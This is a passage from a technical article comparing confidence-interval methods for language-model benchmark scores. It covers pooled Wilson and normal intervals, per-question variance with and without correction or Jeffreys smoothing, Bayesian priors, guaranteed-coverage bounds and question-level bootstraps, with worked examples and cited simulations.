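The jumps occur because the number of successes has to be a whole number. When p is 0.005 and a sample has exactly one success, the interval's upper limit just reaches 0.005 with 591 trials but falls just short with 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one success, so the extra trial lowers coverage by about 15 points. The same drop occurs in the interval for a model that fails 0.5% of the time.

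In the second row of the table, the normal interval has only 91.9% coverage, even though the expected numbers of successes and failures are both 20. Textbooks often say the interval is safe if both are at least 5 or 10.

The coverage of the Wilson interval also fluctuates, but it stays much closer to 95%. Brown and colleagues looked at the worst coverage among small success probabilities that give at least 10 expected successes. As the number of trials grows, it approaches 93.8% for the Wilson interval and 90.5% for the normal interval. They recommend the Wilson or the pooled Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger samples, they find these two and Agresti–Coull perform about equally well, and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to explain.

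The Wilson interval can have low coverage when the true accuracy is very close to 0 or 1. In large samples, coverage falls to 83.8% when the expected number of wrong answers in the whole evaluation is about 0.18. For 120 trials, that means a true accuracy of about 99.85%. A single wrong answer then pushes the upper limit below the true value, so the interval contains the true value only when the model makes no mistakes, which happens 83.8% of the time. Brown and colleagues describe a small adjustment that removes these drops in coverage.

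Bowyer and colleagues ran a simulation designed to resemble language model evaluations. They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), which gave 80,000 simulated evaluations in all. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. An otherwise accurate interval would have the same coverage if it used a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96. The normal interval did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% coverage at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all values of the true accuracy as equally likely.

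The 92.5% figure is an average over all possible accuracies, so it understates the problem for models with very high scores. Anglin simulated accuracies from 50% to 95% with between 10 and 250 trials. At a true accuracy of 95%, the normal interval covered the true value about two-thirds of the time with 20 trials and 40.1% of the time with 10. Coverage is so low with 10 trials because a model with 95% accuracy gets all 10 answers right 59.9% of the time, and the interval then contains only 100%.

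In the same simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, at 11 trials and a true accuracy of 95%, where 9 correct out of 11 gives an upper limit of 94.9%, just below the true value. The Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval's was almost always above 95%.

The basic bootstrap does not solve the small-sample problem. If all the observed answers are correct, every resample is perfect too, and the interval again has zero width. Anglin found that the bootstrap's coverage was too low, as did Bowyer and colleagues. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against using the basic bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software package for analysing evaluations, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than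 15 items.

Averages can hide poor coverage at particular accuracies, so Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, counted the combinations of sample size and success probability at which each method reached its nominal level. For up to 100 trials, coverage was at least 95% in 14% of combinations for the normal interval, 61% for Wilson and 75% for the version that adds two successes and two failures. The large gap between the normal and Wilson intervals is more informative than the ranking of Wilson and the adjusted version. Coverage for each combination was estimated from 1,000 simulated samples, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, and a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would fail about half the time. The criterion also favors intervals that are too wide, since 99% coverage passes and 94.9% fails.

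Whether extra width is a fault depends on what the interval is for. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the nominal level. Dembinski and Schmelling argue that the extra width is misleading in charts with many error bars. If each bar is a 68% interval, readers expect about two-thirds of the bars to contain the true values, and they use this to judge whether a model fits the data. Clopper–Pearson bars would contain them too often, which would make a poor fit look acceptable. Anglin considers the extra width modest and finds Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Agresti–Coull all reasonable. For a benchmark with independent trials, the choice among these three matters much less than avoiding the normal interval when there are few trials or the score is extreme.

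### What changes when questions differ in difficulty

Wilson's method corrects the value of p that the normal interval uses to calculate the variance, but it still assumes that the variance is p(1−p)/(qn). That assumption is wrong when several runs share a question and the p_j differ.

Both pooled intervals depend only on the total number of correct answers and trials. All three imaginary benchmarks in the previous section have 60 correct answers out of 120, so they have the same Wilson interval, 41.2% to 58.8%, although their correct standard errors differ widely.

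In the shared example, switching from the normal to the Wilson interval moves the limits by at most about 0.6 points. Using the right variance changes the interval much more. The standard errors from the previous section give a margin of 4.9 points for fixed-set accuracy and 14.9 points for population accuracy, compared with 8.4 or 8.5 points for the pooled intervals. As the earlier identity showed, pooling makes the interval too wide for fixed-set accuracy and too narrow for population accuracy.

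Wilson intervals can be much too narrow when many trials share the same conditions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how language models reason in strategic games, with repeated trials that shared a game, a prompt and a history of play. The study compared Wilson intervals with intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of related trials. The bootstrap intervals were a median 4.1 times as wide for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide when the study combined the models. The study's charts show the wider interval where the two methods disagreed.

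For fixed-set accuracy, the pooled Wilson interval is a cautious choice because it always errs toward being too wide, but it can be far wider than necessary. Since W and B add up to p(1−p), Wilson's test uses the largest variance possible for each candidate value of p.

Dembinski and Schmelling adapt Wilson's method for particle detectors, where background events add noise to the counts. They replace the binomial variance in the test with one that includes this noise and solve for p as before. But the resulting interval can extend outside the range from 0 to 1, and it resembles the normal interval when the added noise is large.

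This approach is difficult to apply to a fixed benchmark because the candidate accuracy does not determine the variance. At an accuracy of 50%, W can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, depending on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Evaluators have to estimate W from the results broken down by question, and pooling discards that breakdown.

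## Variance estimated question by question, with and without Jeffreys smoothing

The variance of a score around fixed-set accuracy is W/(qn), where W is the mean of p_j(1−p_j). The intervals in this section estimate W from the results on each question, so most of them are narrower than the pooled intervals when the model's runs usually agree. They all assume that runs on the same question are independent and share one p_j.

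### The plug-in interval and its correction

The most direct method puts each observed rate p̂_j in place of p_j. This gives the per-question plug-in interval:

score ± z·√V, where V = Σ p̂_j(1−p̂_j)/(nq²)

In the 30-question example, the terms p̂_j(1−p̂_j) add up to 1.6875, so V is 1.6875/(4 × 30²), or 0.00047. The interval is 65.8% ± 4.2 points, about half the width of the pooled intervals.

This interval is too narrow on average. To see why, write E[·] for an average over repeated evaluations. The observed rate p̂_j has mean p_j and variance p_j(1−p_j)/n, so its square has mean p_j² + p_j(1−p_j)/n. Then:

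E[p̂_j(1−p̂_j)] = E[p̂_j] − E[p̂_j²]

= p_j − p_j² − p_j(1−p_j)/n

= (n−1)/n · p_j(1−p_j)

The shortfall arises because the runs scatter less around their own average than around the true probability. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same identity matters in a training method where a model answers each prompt several times and learns from the differences between the answers. The squared deviations of n answers from their own mean add up to (n−1)p(1−p) on average, not np(1−p).

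With 4 runs per question, the plug-in estimate of the variance is too low by a quarter, which makes the interval 13% too narrow. Even on a very large benchmark, a nominal 95% plug-in interval would have about 91% coverage with 4 runs per question and 83% with 2.

Multiplying V by n/(n−1) removes the bias, whatever the p_j are. In the example, the corrected per-question interval is 65.8% ± 4.9 points, or 60.9% to 70.7%.

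The correction needs at least two runs per question because no formula can estimate p_j(1−p_j) without bias from a single run. The expected value of any statistic computed from n runs is a polynomial in p_j of degree at most n, and p_j(1−p_j) has degree 2. Ye uses the same argument to prove that some related variances have no unbiased estimator for any number of runs.

### Why the corrected interval is still noisy

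A question with 0 or 4 correct runs out of 4 adds nothing to the estimated variance, even if its p_j is 0.05 or 0.95. The chance that all n runs agree is p_j^n + (1−p_j)^n, which is 81% for 4 runs at either of those values.

The true value of p_j(1−p_j) for such a question is 0.0475. The corrected estimate equals this on average, but it is 0 in 81% of evaluations and at least 0.25, more than five times the true value, in the rest.

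These errors largely cancel on a benchmark with thousands of questions, but they may not on a small one. The error bar in the example depends entirely on the 8 questions with mixed results, and the standard error of the estimate of W is roughly a third of the estimate. If one more question had 3 correct runs instead of 4, the margin would be 5.2 points instead of 4.9.

Like the normal interval, this interval performs worst at high scores. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 30 questions and solves each of the other 10 with probability 0.95, so its fixed-set accuracy is 98.3%. With 4 runs per question, it gets every answer right in 13% of evaluations (0.95⁴⁰). The estimated variance is then zero, with or without the 4/3 correction, and the interval is the single point 100%, which misses the true accuracy. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval therefore cannot exceed 87%.

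Scores this high are no longer unusual. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, leading models have saturated the easier final-answer competitions on MathArena.

### Resampling runs within each question

Some evaluators use a bootstrap that keeps the questions fixed and resamples only the runs within each question, drawing n runs with replacement from the n observed.

Bootstrapping runs within each question has the same bias as the plug-in. A run drawn at random from question j's results is correct with probability p̂_j, so the average of n such draws has variance p̂_j(1−p̂_j)/n. The bootstrap variance of the score therefore converges to V over many repetitions. Drawing n−1 runs per question instead of n gives the corrected variance.

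Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) has error bars based on variance estimated within each question. The benchmark has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which gene researchers had knocked out in a set of samples. At least one human expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Each model attempted every question five times. In the captions of both accuracy charts, Anthropic describes the error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticised this wording for omitting the type of bar and its confidence level.

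With five runs, this resampling underestimates the variance by a fifth, so the bars are about 11% too short unless Anthropic corrected for that. Without that correction, bars meant as 95% intervals would have about 92% coverage at best, and bars meant as one standard error would have roughly 63% coverage instead of 68%.

The page also shows that the two sets of questions differ in run-to-run noise. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of five attempts. For the harder set, it solved 44% that often and another 44% only once or twice. The error bar for the human-solvable set therefore depends on relatively few questions with mixed results.

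Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote this analysis for Anthropic, takes five successes out of five as a sign of a reliable method. That inference is too strong for any single question, since a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all five 33% of the time. The bootstrap has the same problem because such a question stays at 100% in every resample.

Vals AI, which also publishes results on the benchmark, instead runs it in full three times and shows the standard error across the three scores. Wang found this whole-run approach imprecise. It avoids the plug-in's bias if the standard deviation uses the divisor n−1, but with only three scores a 95% interval would need a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96.

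### Jeffreys smoothing

Smoothing gives questions with unanimous results some variance. With the extra half a success and half a failure, the observed rate becomes:

p̃_j = (x_j + 0.5)/(n + 1)

This is the posterior mean of p_j under the Jeffreys prior, and it replaces p̂_j only in the variance. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests the coverage of five intervals, including the Jeffreys-smoothed one, using 4 runs per question.

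With 4 runs, smoothing turns an observed rate of 0 into 0.1 and a rate of 1 into 0.9. Ellison and colleagues use the same estimate to choose training prompts, based on how likely a model is to fail a prompt eight times in a row. After four failures out of four, that probability is 100% with the unsmoothed rate and 43% (0.9⁸) with the smoothed rate. Their trained models were less accurate when they left the smoothing out. That is a good reason not to treat 0 out of 4 as a true rate of 0, but it is not evidence about the coverage of a confidence interval.

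The table shows what each question adds to the estimate of the p_j(1−p_j) with 4 runs, and the totals for the example.

| Correct runs out of 4 | Questions in the example | Plug-in | Corrected | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 3 | 5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Total over 30 questions | | 1.6875 | 2.25 | 3.78 |
| 95% margin | | ±4.2 points | ±4.9 points | ±6.4 points |

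The smoothed interval is 59.5% to 72.2%. More than half of its variance comes from the 22 questions on which all four runs agreed.

To find the average value of the smoothed variance, multiply out p̃_j(1−p̃_j):

p̃_j(1−p̃_j) = (x_j + ½)(n − x_j + ½)/(n+1)² = [x_j(n−x_j) + n/2 + ¼]/(n+1)²

The proof of the plug-in's bias implies that x_j(n−x_j) has mean n(n−1)·p_j(1−p_j). With n = 4, this gives:

E[p̃_j(1−p̃_j)] = 0.09 + 0.48·p_j(1−p_j)

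This average is larger than p_j(1−p_j) when p_j is below about 0.22 or above about 0.78, and smaller in between. At p_j = 0.5, the average is 0.21 instead of 0.25. At 0.05 or 0.95, it is 0.113 instead of 0.0475, and at 0 or 1 it is 0.09 instead of 0.

The same algebra holds for the data themselves. With 4 runs, the smoothed estimate of W is always exactly 0.09 + 0.48Ŵ, where Ŵ is the corrected estimate. In the example, 0.09 + 0.48 × 0.075 gives 0.126, which is 3.78/30. Another way to write it is:

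smoothed estimate = 48% × Ŵ + 52% × 0.173

Smoothing therefore combines the corrected estimate with a fixed guess, and with 4 runs the guess gets slightly more weight than the estimate. The guess is close to 0.167, the W of the imaginary benchmark whose success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Only more runs per question reduce the weight on the guess, so the bias does not average out on a larger benchmark. With 300 questions in the same proportions as the example, the corrected estimate would be about three times as precise, but the smoothed variance would still be 68% higher than the corrected one, and the smoothed interval 30% wider.

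| Runs per question | Share of the variance the plug-in misses | Weight on the guess in the smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

With a single run, the smoothed estimate of W is 0.1875 whatever the results, because p̃_j is always 0.25 or 0.75. For larger n, the weight on the guess is roughly 3/n.

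The error introduced by smoothing depends on the model. In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, with five runs per problem, the within-question variance W was 0.087 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.011 for Qwen-Turbo. Smoothing would increase the full width of the fixed-set interval from 5.2 to about 6.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 1.9 to about 5 points for Qwen-Turbo, whose runs almost always agreed. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each question, a smoothed interval based on four runs would instead be about 8% too narrow.

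When all 120 answers in the 30-question test are correct, the plug-in and corrected intervals have zero width. The smoothed interval is 100% ± 5.4 points, or 94.6% to 105.4%. Evaluators can cut off the impossible upper limit at 100%, but the lower limit is also questionable. It comes from treating the model as if it failed each question 10% of the time, and such a model would get all 120 answers right only about three times in a million. The pooled Wilson interval for the same data starts at 96.9%.

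For scores above 90% based on 4 runs per question, the smoothed interval is always wider than the pooled normal interval, because the smoothed estimate of W is at least 0.09 and score(1−score) is less than that. Pooling already tends to overstate the uncertainty about a fixed set of questions, so on the easiest benchmarks smoothing removes the advantage of estimating variance question by question. Smoothing does prevent the interval from collapsing to zero width, which helps on small benchmarks with few runs. On a large benchmark with at least two runs per question, the corrected variance is the better estimate, because averaging over many questions reduces its noise but not the bias from smoothing.

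### A uniform prior on every question

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian method that changes the centre of the interval as well as its width. They start with a separate uniform prior for each question, which has the effect of adding one success and one failure to it. The posterior mean for question j is m_j = (x_j+1)/(n+2), and the method reports:

μ = (1/q) · Σ m_j

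σ² = Σ m_j(1−m_j)/(q²(n+3))

Here μ is the estimate of accuracy and σ is its posterior standard deviation. With many questions, the posterior is close to normal, so μ ± 1.96σ is a 95% credible interval, meaning it contains the accuracy with 95% probability if the prior is right.

In the example, μ is 60.6%, although the model answered 65.8% of the attempts correctly. The interval is 60.6% ± 5.5 points, or 55.1% to 66.0%, so the observed score is only just inside it.

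Hariri and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. A uniform prior is a natural default for an evaluator with no earlier evidence about the model. If the p_j do come from the prior, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error than μ. The formulas for μ and σ are exact for any number of questions and runs, and σ stays above zero even when all the results agree. The method extends to grading with more than two categories, such as partial credit. When every model has the same number of runs, it ranks them in the same order as their plain average scores.

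The ranking result follows from a simple relationship:

μ = (n·score + 1)/(n + 2)

With 4 runs, this moves every score a third of the way towards 50%. A comparison of two models is unaffected, because the gap between their scores and its standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Most of the paper is about ranking, and its reference rankings use 80 runs per question. With that many runs, a score of 65.8% would move by only 0.4 points.

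The method is hard to defend as an interval for accuracy after a few runs. The shift towards 50% does not depend on the number of questions, but σ shrinks as questions are added. With 300 questions in the same proportions as the example, the interval would be 58.8% to 62.3%, while the corrected per-question interval would be 64.3% to 67.4%. A model that was correct on all 120 attempts in the 30-question test would get an interval of 78.3% to 88.4%.

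The underlying problem is that vague priors for 30 individual questions together imply a strong prior for their average. If each p_j is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average of 30 of them falls between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. For 500 questions, the range is about 47.5% to 52.5%. An evaluator who knows nothing about a model has no reason to be so sure that its accuracy is near 50%.

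The results can also contradict the prior. If the p_j were uniformly distributed, each count from 0 to 4 correct runs would be equally likely and would occur on about 6 of the 30 questions. In the example, 16 questions have 4 correct runs and only 2 have 3.

Hariri and colleagues cite the small-sample results of Bowyer and colleagues in support of uniform priors. Those results come from the simulations with independent questions described earlier, which put a single uniform prior on the model's overall accuracy. That prior adds two imaginary answers to the whole evaluation and would move the example from 65.8% to 65.6%. A separate prior for each of 30 questions adds 60 imaginary answers to 120 real ones, so the good coverage in those simulations is not evidence for the question-by-question version.

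The shift can be undone. Hariri and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of the plain average is σ times a scaling factor, which is 1.5 with 4 runs. In the example, this gives 65.8% ± 8.2 points, an interval almost as wide as the pooled normal one.

Evaluators can also replace the uniform prior with results from a related model, such as an earlier version of the one they are testing. Hariri and colleagues simulated this with eight artificial models on 30 questions, using 1 to 16 runs of the old version as the prior. The old runs improved the ranking when there were few new runs. But with 16 old runs, the ranking became less accurate than under the uniform prior as new runs accumulated, because the old results outweighed the new ones. They conclude that evaluators should use such priors sparingly.

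### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

The plug-in, corrected and smoothed intervals have only approximate coverage, because they rely on a normal distribution and an estimated variance. Ye constructs intervals whose coverage is at least the nominal level for any number of questions and runs and any fixed p_j, as long as the runs are independent.

The method extends Wilson's test from candidate accuracies, which do not determine W, to whole candidate distributions of the p_j, which do. One candidate might be "half the questions at 0.9 and half at 0.2". The calculation has four steps:

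1. For each threshold k, find T_k, the share of questions with at least k correct runs. In the example, T_1 to T_4 are 80%, 70%, 60% and 53.3%.
2. For each candidate distribution, work out the expected value of T_k and the variance V_k/q that T_k would have if the questions stayed the same.
3. Keep the candidate if every observed T_k is within √(2L·V_k/q) + L/(3q) of its expected value. Here L = ln(2K/0.05) for a 95% interval, and K is the number of thresholds.
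4. Report the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest among the surviving candidates. A computer can find them by linear programming.

The margin in step 3 comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability of a large deviation at any sample size. Each T_k can be too high or too low, which gives 2K possible failures, and L is chosen so that each has probability at most 0.05/(2K). The true distribution of the p_j is therefore kept in at least 95% of evaluations, and whenever it is kept, the interval contains the true value of the quantity.

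The guarantee covers every bounded average over questions, including fixed-set accuracy. It holds even if the evaluator chooses which average to report after seeing the results.

The interval is wide for a small benchmark. With 30 questions and four thresholds, L is 5.08, so the second term of the margin alone is 5.6 points. In the example, one distribution that is not ruled out has 64.5% of the questions at 0.999, 27% at 0.5 and the rest at 0. Its average is 78%, so the interval reaches at least 12 points above the score, compared with 4.9 points for the corrected interval.

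An evaluator who needs a guarantee for accuracy alone has a simpler option. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 that Ye uses elsewhere in the paper, applies to independent answers even when their success probabilities differ. It gives:

score ± √(ln(2/0.05)/(2qn))

In the example, this interval is 65.8% ± 12.4 points. It is about two and a half times as wide as the corrected interval, and also wider than the pooled intervals.

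Ye's intervals are wide partly because they are more conservative than the nominal level requires. In simulations with 100,000 draws for each setting, the true distribution failed the test in at most 0.2% of draws, although the method allows 5%. Two causes are that Bernstein's inequality is loose for outcomes with small variance and that the method splits the 5% among all the thresholds.

Most of the widths Ye reports are for quantities other than average accuracy. The main one approximates the share of problems that a model can ever solve. It counts a problem fully if p_j is above a small cut-off, such as 1%, and in proportion to p_j below it. With the 1% cut-off, the intervals for this quantity were 32 to 39 points wide on simulated benchmarks of 30 problems. In tests that resampled real results for 1,022 combinations of problem and model, the width was 28 points with 32 runs and 6 points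 with 512. This quantity is much harder to estimate than average accuracy because it depends on whether the success probability of unsolved problems is zero or merely small.

The paper's warning about a "plug-in bootstrap" also concerns these quantities. In the tests on real results, the coverage of that bootstrap fell to zero in some settings with 32 runs. It resampled problems, not the runs within them, and its estimate was biased because it treated a problem with no successes in 32 runs as unsolvable. The average score does not have this bias, since each p̂_j is an unbiased estimate of p_j. The poor coverage is therefore not evidence against the per-question intervals for accuracy.

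The guarantee is most useful for quantities that an average doesn't measure, such as the share of problems a model solves at least half the time. Ye compared a small reasoning model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using 128 runs on each of 1,060 mathematics problems. This share was between 56.9% and 65.3% for the original and between 67.0% and 72.4% for the trained version. The interval for the difference was 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points.

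Even Ye recommends a different method for average accuracy, which is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is no larger than the number of runs, Ye advises using the standard unbiased estimate of pass@k, which is the score itself when k = 1, and comparing models through their paired results on the same problems.

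## Intervals for accuracy on new questions

An interval for population accuracy has to include the random variation in which questions went into the benchmark, which the per-question intervals leave out. It is simpler to calculate because it uses only the observed rates p̂_j, but it requires the questions to be independent draws from the wider population. This rules out benchmarks with several questions about one passage.

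### The question-SD interval

Averaging the runs of each question leaves q numbers, one per question. The question-SD interval treats them as a simple random sample:

score ± z·s/√q

Here s is the standard deviation of the p̂_j, with the divisor q−1. Miller recommends this calculation for evaluations with repeated runs. In the 30-question example, s is 0.418 and s/√30 is 7.6 points, so the interval is 65.8% ± 14.9 points, or 50.9% to 80.8%. The pooled normal interval for the same answers was 65.8% ± 8.5 points.

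The formula has no separate term for run-to-run noise because s² already includes it. On average s² equals B + W/n, so s²/q estimates the whole population variance without bias.

The pooled variance is (B + W)/(qn). Subtracting it gives the average shortfall from pooling:

(B + W/n)/q − (B + W)/(qn) = B(1 − 1/n)/q

Averaging over n runs per question divides the within-question variance, W, by n. Pooling the runs treats extra runs as extra questions, so it also divides the between-question variance, B, by n and understates the total variance. This error disappears when there is only one run per question.

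The opposite mistake is to use the formula for a proportion with the number of questions as the number of trials, score(1−score)/q. This is right for a single run, but with four runs it ignores the reduction in variance from averaging. In the example it gives a margin of 17.0 points. Miller found a similar error in the report on the Llama 3 models, which applied the formula even to scores that can take fractional values, and this tends to make the intervals too wide.

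The question-SD interval is also a special case of the clustered standard error, which Miller presents for groups of related questions. That method adds up the deviations from the overall score within each group, squares each group's total, and divides the sum of the squares by the square of the number of answers. If each question is a group of n runs, the deviations for question j add up to n(p̂_j − score). The clustered variance is then:

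Σ [n(p̂_j − score)]²/(qn)² = Σ (p̂_j − score)²/q² = (s²/q) · (q−1)/q

The factor (q−1)/q is the only difference. In the example it lowers the standard error from 7.6 to 7.5 points.

This equivalence shows that the question-SD interval does not need runs of the same question to be independent. If a provider cached its answers, the per-question intervals would be far too narrow, but s²/q would still be correct. The question-SD interval fails if something shifts the answers to many questions at once.

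### Allowing for a small number of questions

With few questions, s is an imprecise estimate. The usual remedy replaces 1.96 with the quantile of Student's t distribution with q−1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 questions, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. In the example, the margin grows from 14.9 to 15.6 points, and the interval becomes 50.2% to 81.4%. Extra runs do not change the multiplier, because the sample is still 30 questions.

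The t quantile is exact only when the observed rates follow a normal distribution. Benchmark results are often far from normal, and in the example, 22 of the 30 rates are exactly 0 or 1. With one run per question, every rate is 0 or 1 and s²/q equals score(1−score)/(q−1). The question-SD interval is then almost the same as the normal interval for a proportion, so it has the same problems when the score is near 0 or 1.

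An evaluator predicting the score on 30 new questions needs a wider interval, because the new score has its own sampling error. With the same number of runs, the two errors have equal variance, so the margin grows by a factor of √2, to about 22 points.

### Resampling whole questions

A bootstrap can estimate the same uncertainty by simulation. The one-level version works as follows:

1. Draw q questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
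2. Keep all n results for each question drawn, and compute the average score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting scores.

The variance of these scores is Σ(p̂_j − score)²/q², which equals the clustered variance above. The bootstrap standard error in the example is therefore 7.5 points, which gives a margin of about 14.7 points. The bootstrap interval omits the factor q/(q−1) and the t quantile, so it is about 6% narrower than the t interval with 30 questions and 18% narrower with 10.

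The two-level version adds a step. For each question drawn, it also draws n runs with replacement from that question's n results. This looks more thorough, since chance affects both the questions and the runs, but it counts the run-to-run noise twice. The differences between the p̂_j already include that noise, and redrawing the runs adds more. Zhou and colleagues give the size of the extra variance:

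two-level variance ≈ [B + W/n + ((n−1)/n)·(W/n)]/q

The last term should not be there. In the example, it raises the margin by only 4%, from 14.7 to 15.3 points, because B is much larger than W/n. If B were zero, the two-level interval would be too wide by a factor of √(2 − 1/n), which is 1.32 for four runs and always below √2, or about 1.41.

Zhou and colleagues used the two-level version for their population intervals. They calculated that double-counting widened the intervals by 0.3% to 4.8% in the cases they simulated, and argued that this roughly offsets the slight narrowness of the bootstrap with 99 problems. The two errors have opposite signs, but they are similar in size only for some combinations of q, n and ρ, whereas a t quantile corrects the narrowness directly.

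### A simulation of five bootstraps

In July 2026, engineers at the job site Indeed published a simulation in which double-counting matters much more. The simulated model sorted items into four categories with a true accuracy of 70%. The engineers varied the number of items from 100 to 400 and the runs per item from one to five. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets and resampled each one 5,000 times. The table gives their results for 200 items.

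| Method | Runs per item | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap on a single run | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| One-level bootstrap | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Question-SD interval | 5 | 94.7% | 5.9 points |
| Two-level bootstrap | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Bootstrap keeping one random run per item drawn | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Bootstrap on the most common answer | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

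The one-level bootstrap had coverage between 94.8% and 95.8% in every setting. The standard error of each coverage figure is about 0.5 percentage points, so these results do not distinguish the bootstrap's coverage from that of the question-SD interval or from exactly 95%.

The two-level interval was 31% wider than the one-level interval, as the formula above predicts for this simulation. An item's chance of success depended only on its true category and ranged from 62% to 77%, so the items barely differed in difficulty and ρ was about 0.025. In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, the typical ρ was about 0.74, and by the same formula the two-level interval would be only 2.5% wider. Indeed's ranking of the methods should hold on most benchmarks, but the gaps between the methods would usually be much smaller. The low ρ is also why five runs cut the width by more than half, compared with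 only 13% for four runs in the shared example.

Keeping one random run per item gives the uncertainty of a single-run score, but the reported score averages five runs. Using score(1−score)/q is the same mistake.

The method in the last row of the table fails for a different reason. It bootstraps the most common of several answers, which is correct more often than a single answer, so it doesn't estimate single-answer accuracy. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of success on every item, a majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time. Indeed recommends majority voting only when the deployed system also uses it.

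Double-counting matters more when evaluators compare two systems on the same questions, because much of the questions' difficulty cancels out and ρ for the difference can be close to zero. Indeed gave five small models questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, prompting them once to reason step by step and once to answer directly. On the mathematics questions, ρ for the difference between the prompts was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B. With five runs, a two-level interval would be about 1% too wide for Gemma and 31% too wide for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues also used two-level resampling to compare neighbouring models, so their count of 12 unresolved pairs out of 15 may be slightly too high.

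Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Indeed's results support this view for accuracy, where s/√q gives the same interval without simulation. Indeed's engineers still prefer the bootstrap because it works unchanged for other measures, such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance.

### Wilson intervals with an effective sample size

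Neither the t quantile nor the bootstrap fixes the question-SD interval's problems at extreme scores. Survey statisticians have a repair that keeps the right variance and borrows the shape of the Wilson interval. They convert V, the estimated variance for the chosen target, into an effective sample size:

N* = score(1−score)/V

N* then replaces the number of trials in the Wilson formula. The example gives:

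| Target | V | N* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population accuracy | s²/q = 0.00582 | 39 | 50.1% to 78.7% |
| Fixed-set accuracy | Ŵ/(qn) = 0.000625 | 360 | 60.8% to 70.5% |

For the fixed set, 120 answers can count as 360 trials because the pooled variance is too large for that target.

Kott (2017), in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, explains why the repair helps at high accuracy, where a lucky sample makes the ordinary interval both too high and too narrow. Putting N* into Wilson's test rescales the estimated variance to each candidate accuracy p:

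|score − p| ≤ z·√(V · p(1−p)/[score(1−score)])

When the score is too high, the candidates below it have a larger p(1−p), which offsets the drop in V fully for independent trials but only partly for grouped data. Kott argues that even a partial offset usually leaves less noise than using V alone. The rescaling assumes, as a convenient approximation, that ρ is the same at every candidate accuracy.

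Suppose a model gets 118 of the 120 answers right, with both errors on the same question. The question-SD interval runs from 95.1% to an impossible 101.6%. With N* = 59, the Wilson interval runs from 91.0% to 99.7%. If the two errors fall on different questions instead, N* rises to 122 and the lower limit to 94.2%. At high scores, the interval therefore depends heavily on whether a few errors fall on the same question.

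*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) found that this kind of noise is the method's main weakness. The study simulated 10,000 samples in each of 648 settings. The true proportions were 5%, 10% and 30%, which by symmetry also represent accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70%. People came in groups of up to seven, with an intraclass correlation of up to 0.25. The normal interval did badly even with the true effective sample size. The Wilson interval and the other alternatives did well with the true value, but all of them could fall below 95% coverage when the grouping mattered and N* was estimated from the data.

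One way to allow for the uncertainty in V is to reduce N*. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for surveys by using an effective sample size, reduced further with t quantiles. In their limited simulations, this interval had better coverage than normal intervals. The US National Center for Health Statistics has required it in reliability checks since 2017, according to Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*. A later variant by Dean and Pagano multiplies N* by (1.96/t)². In the example, this lowers N* from 39 to about 36 and widens the Wilson interval to 49.4%–79.2%.

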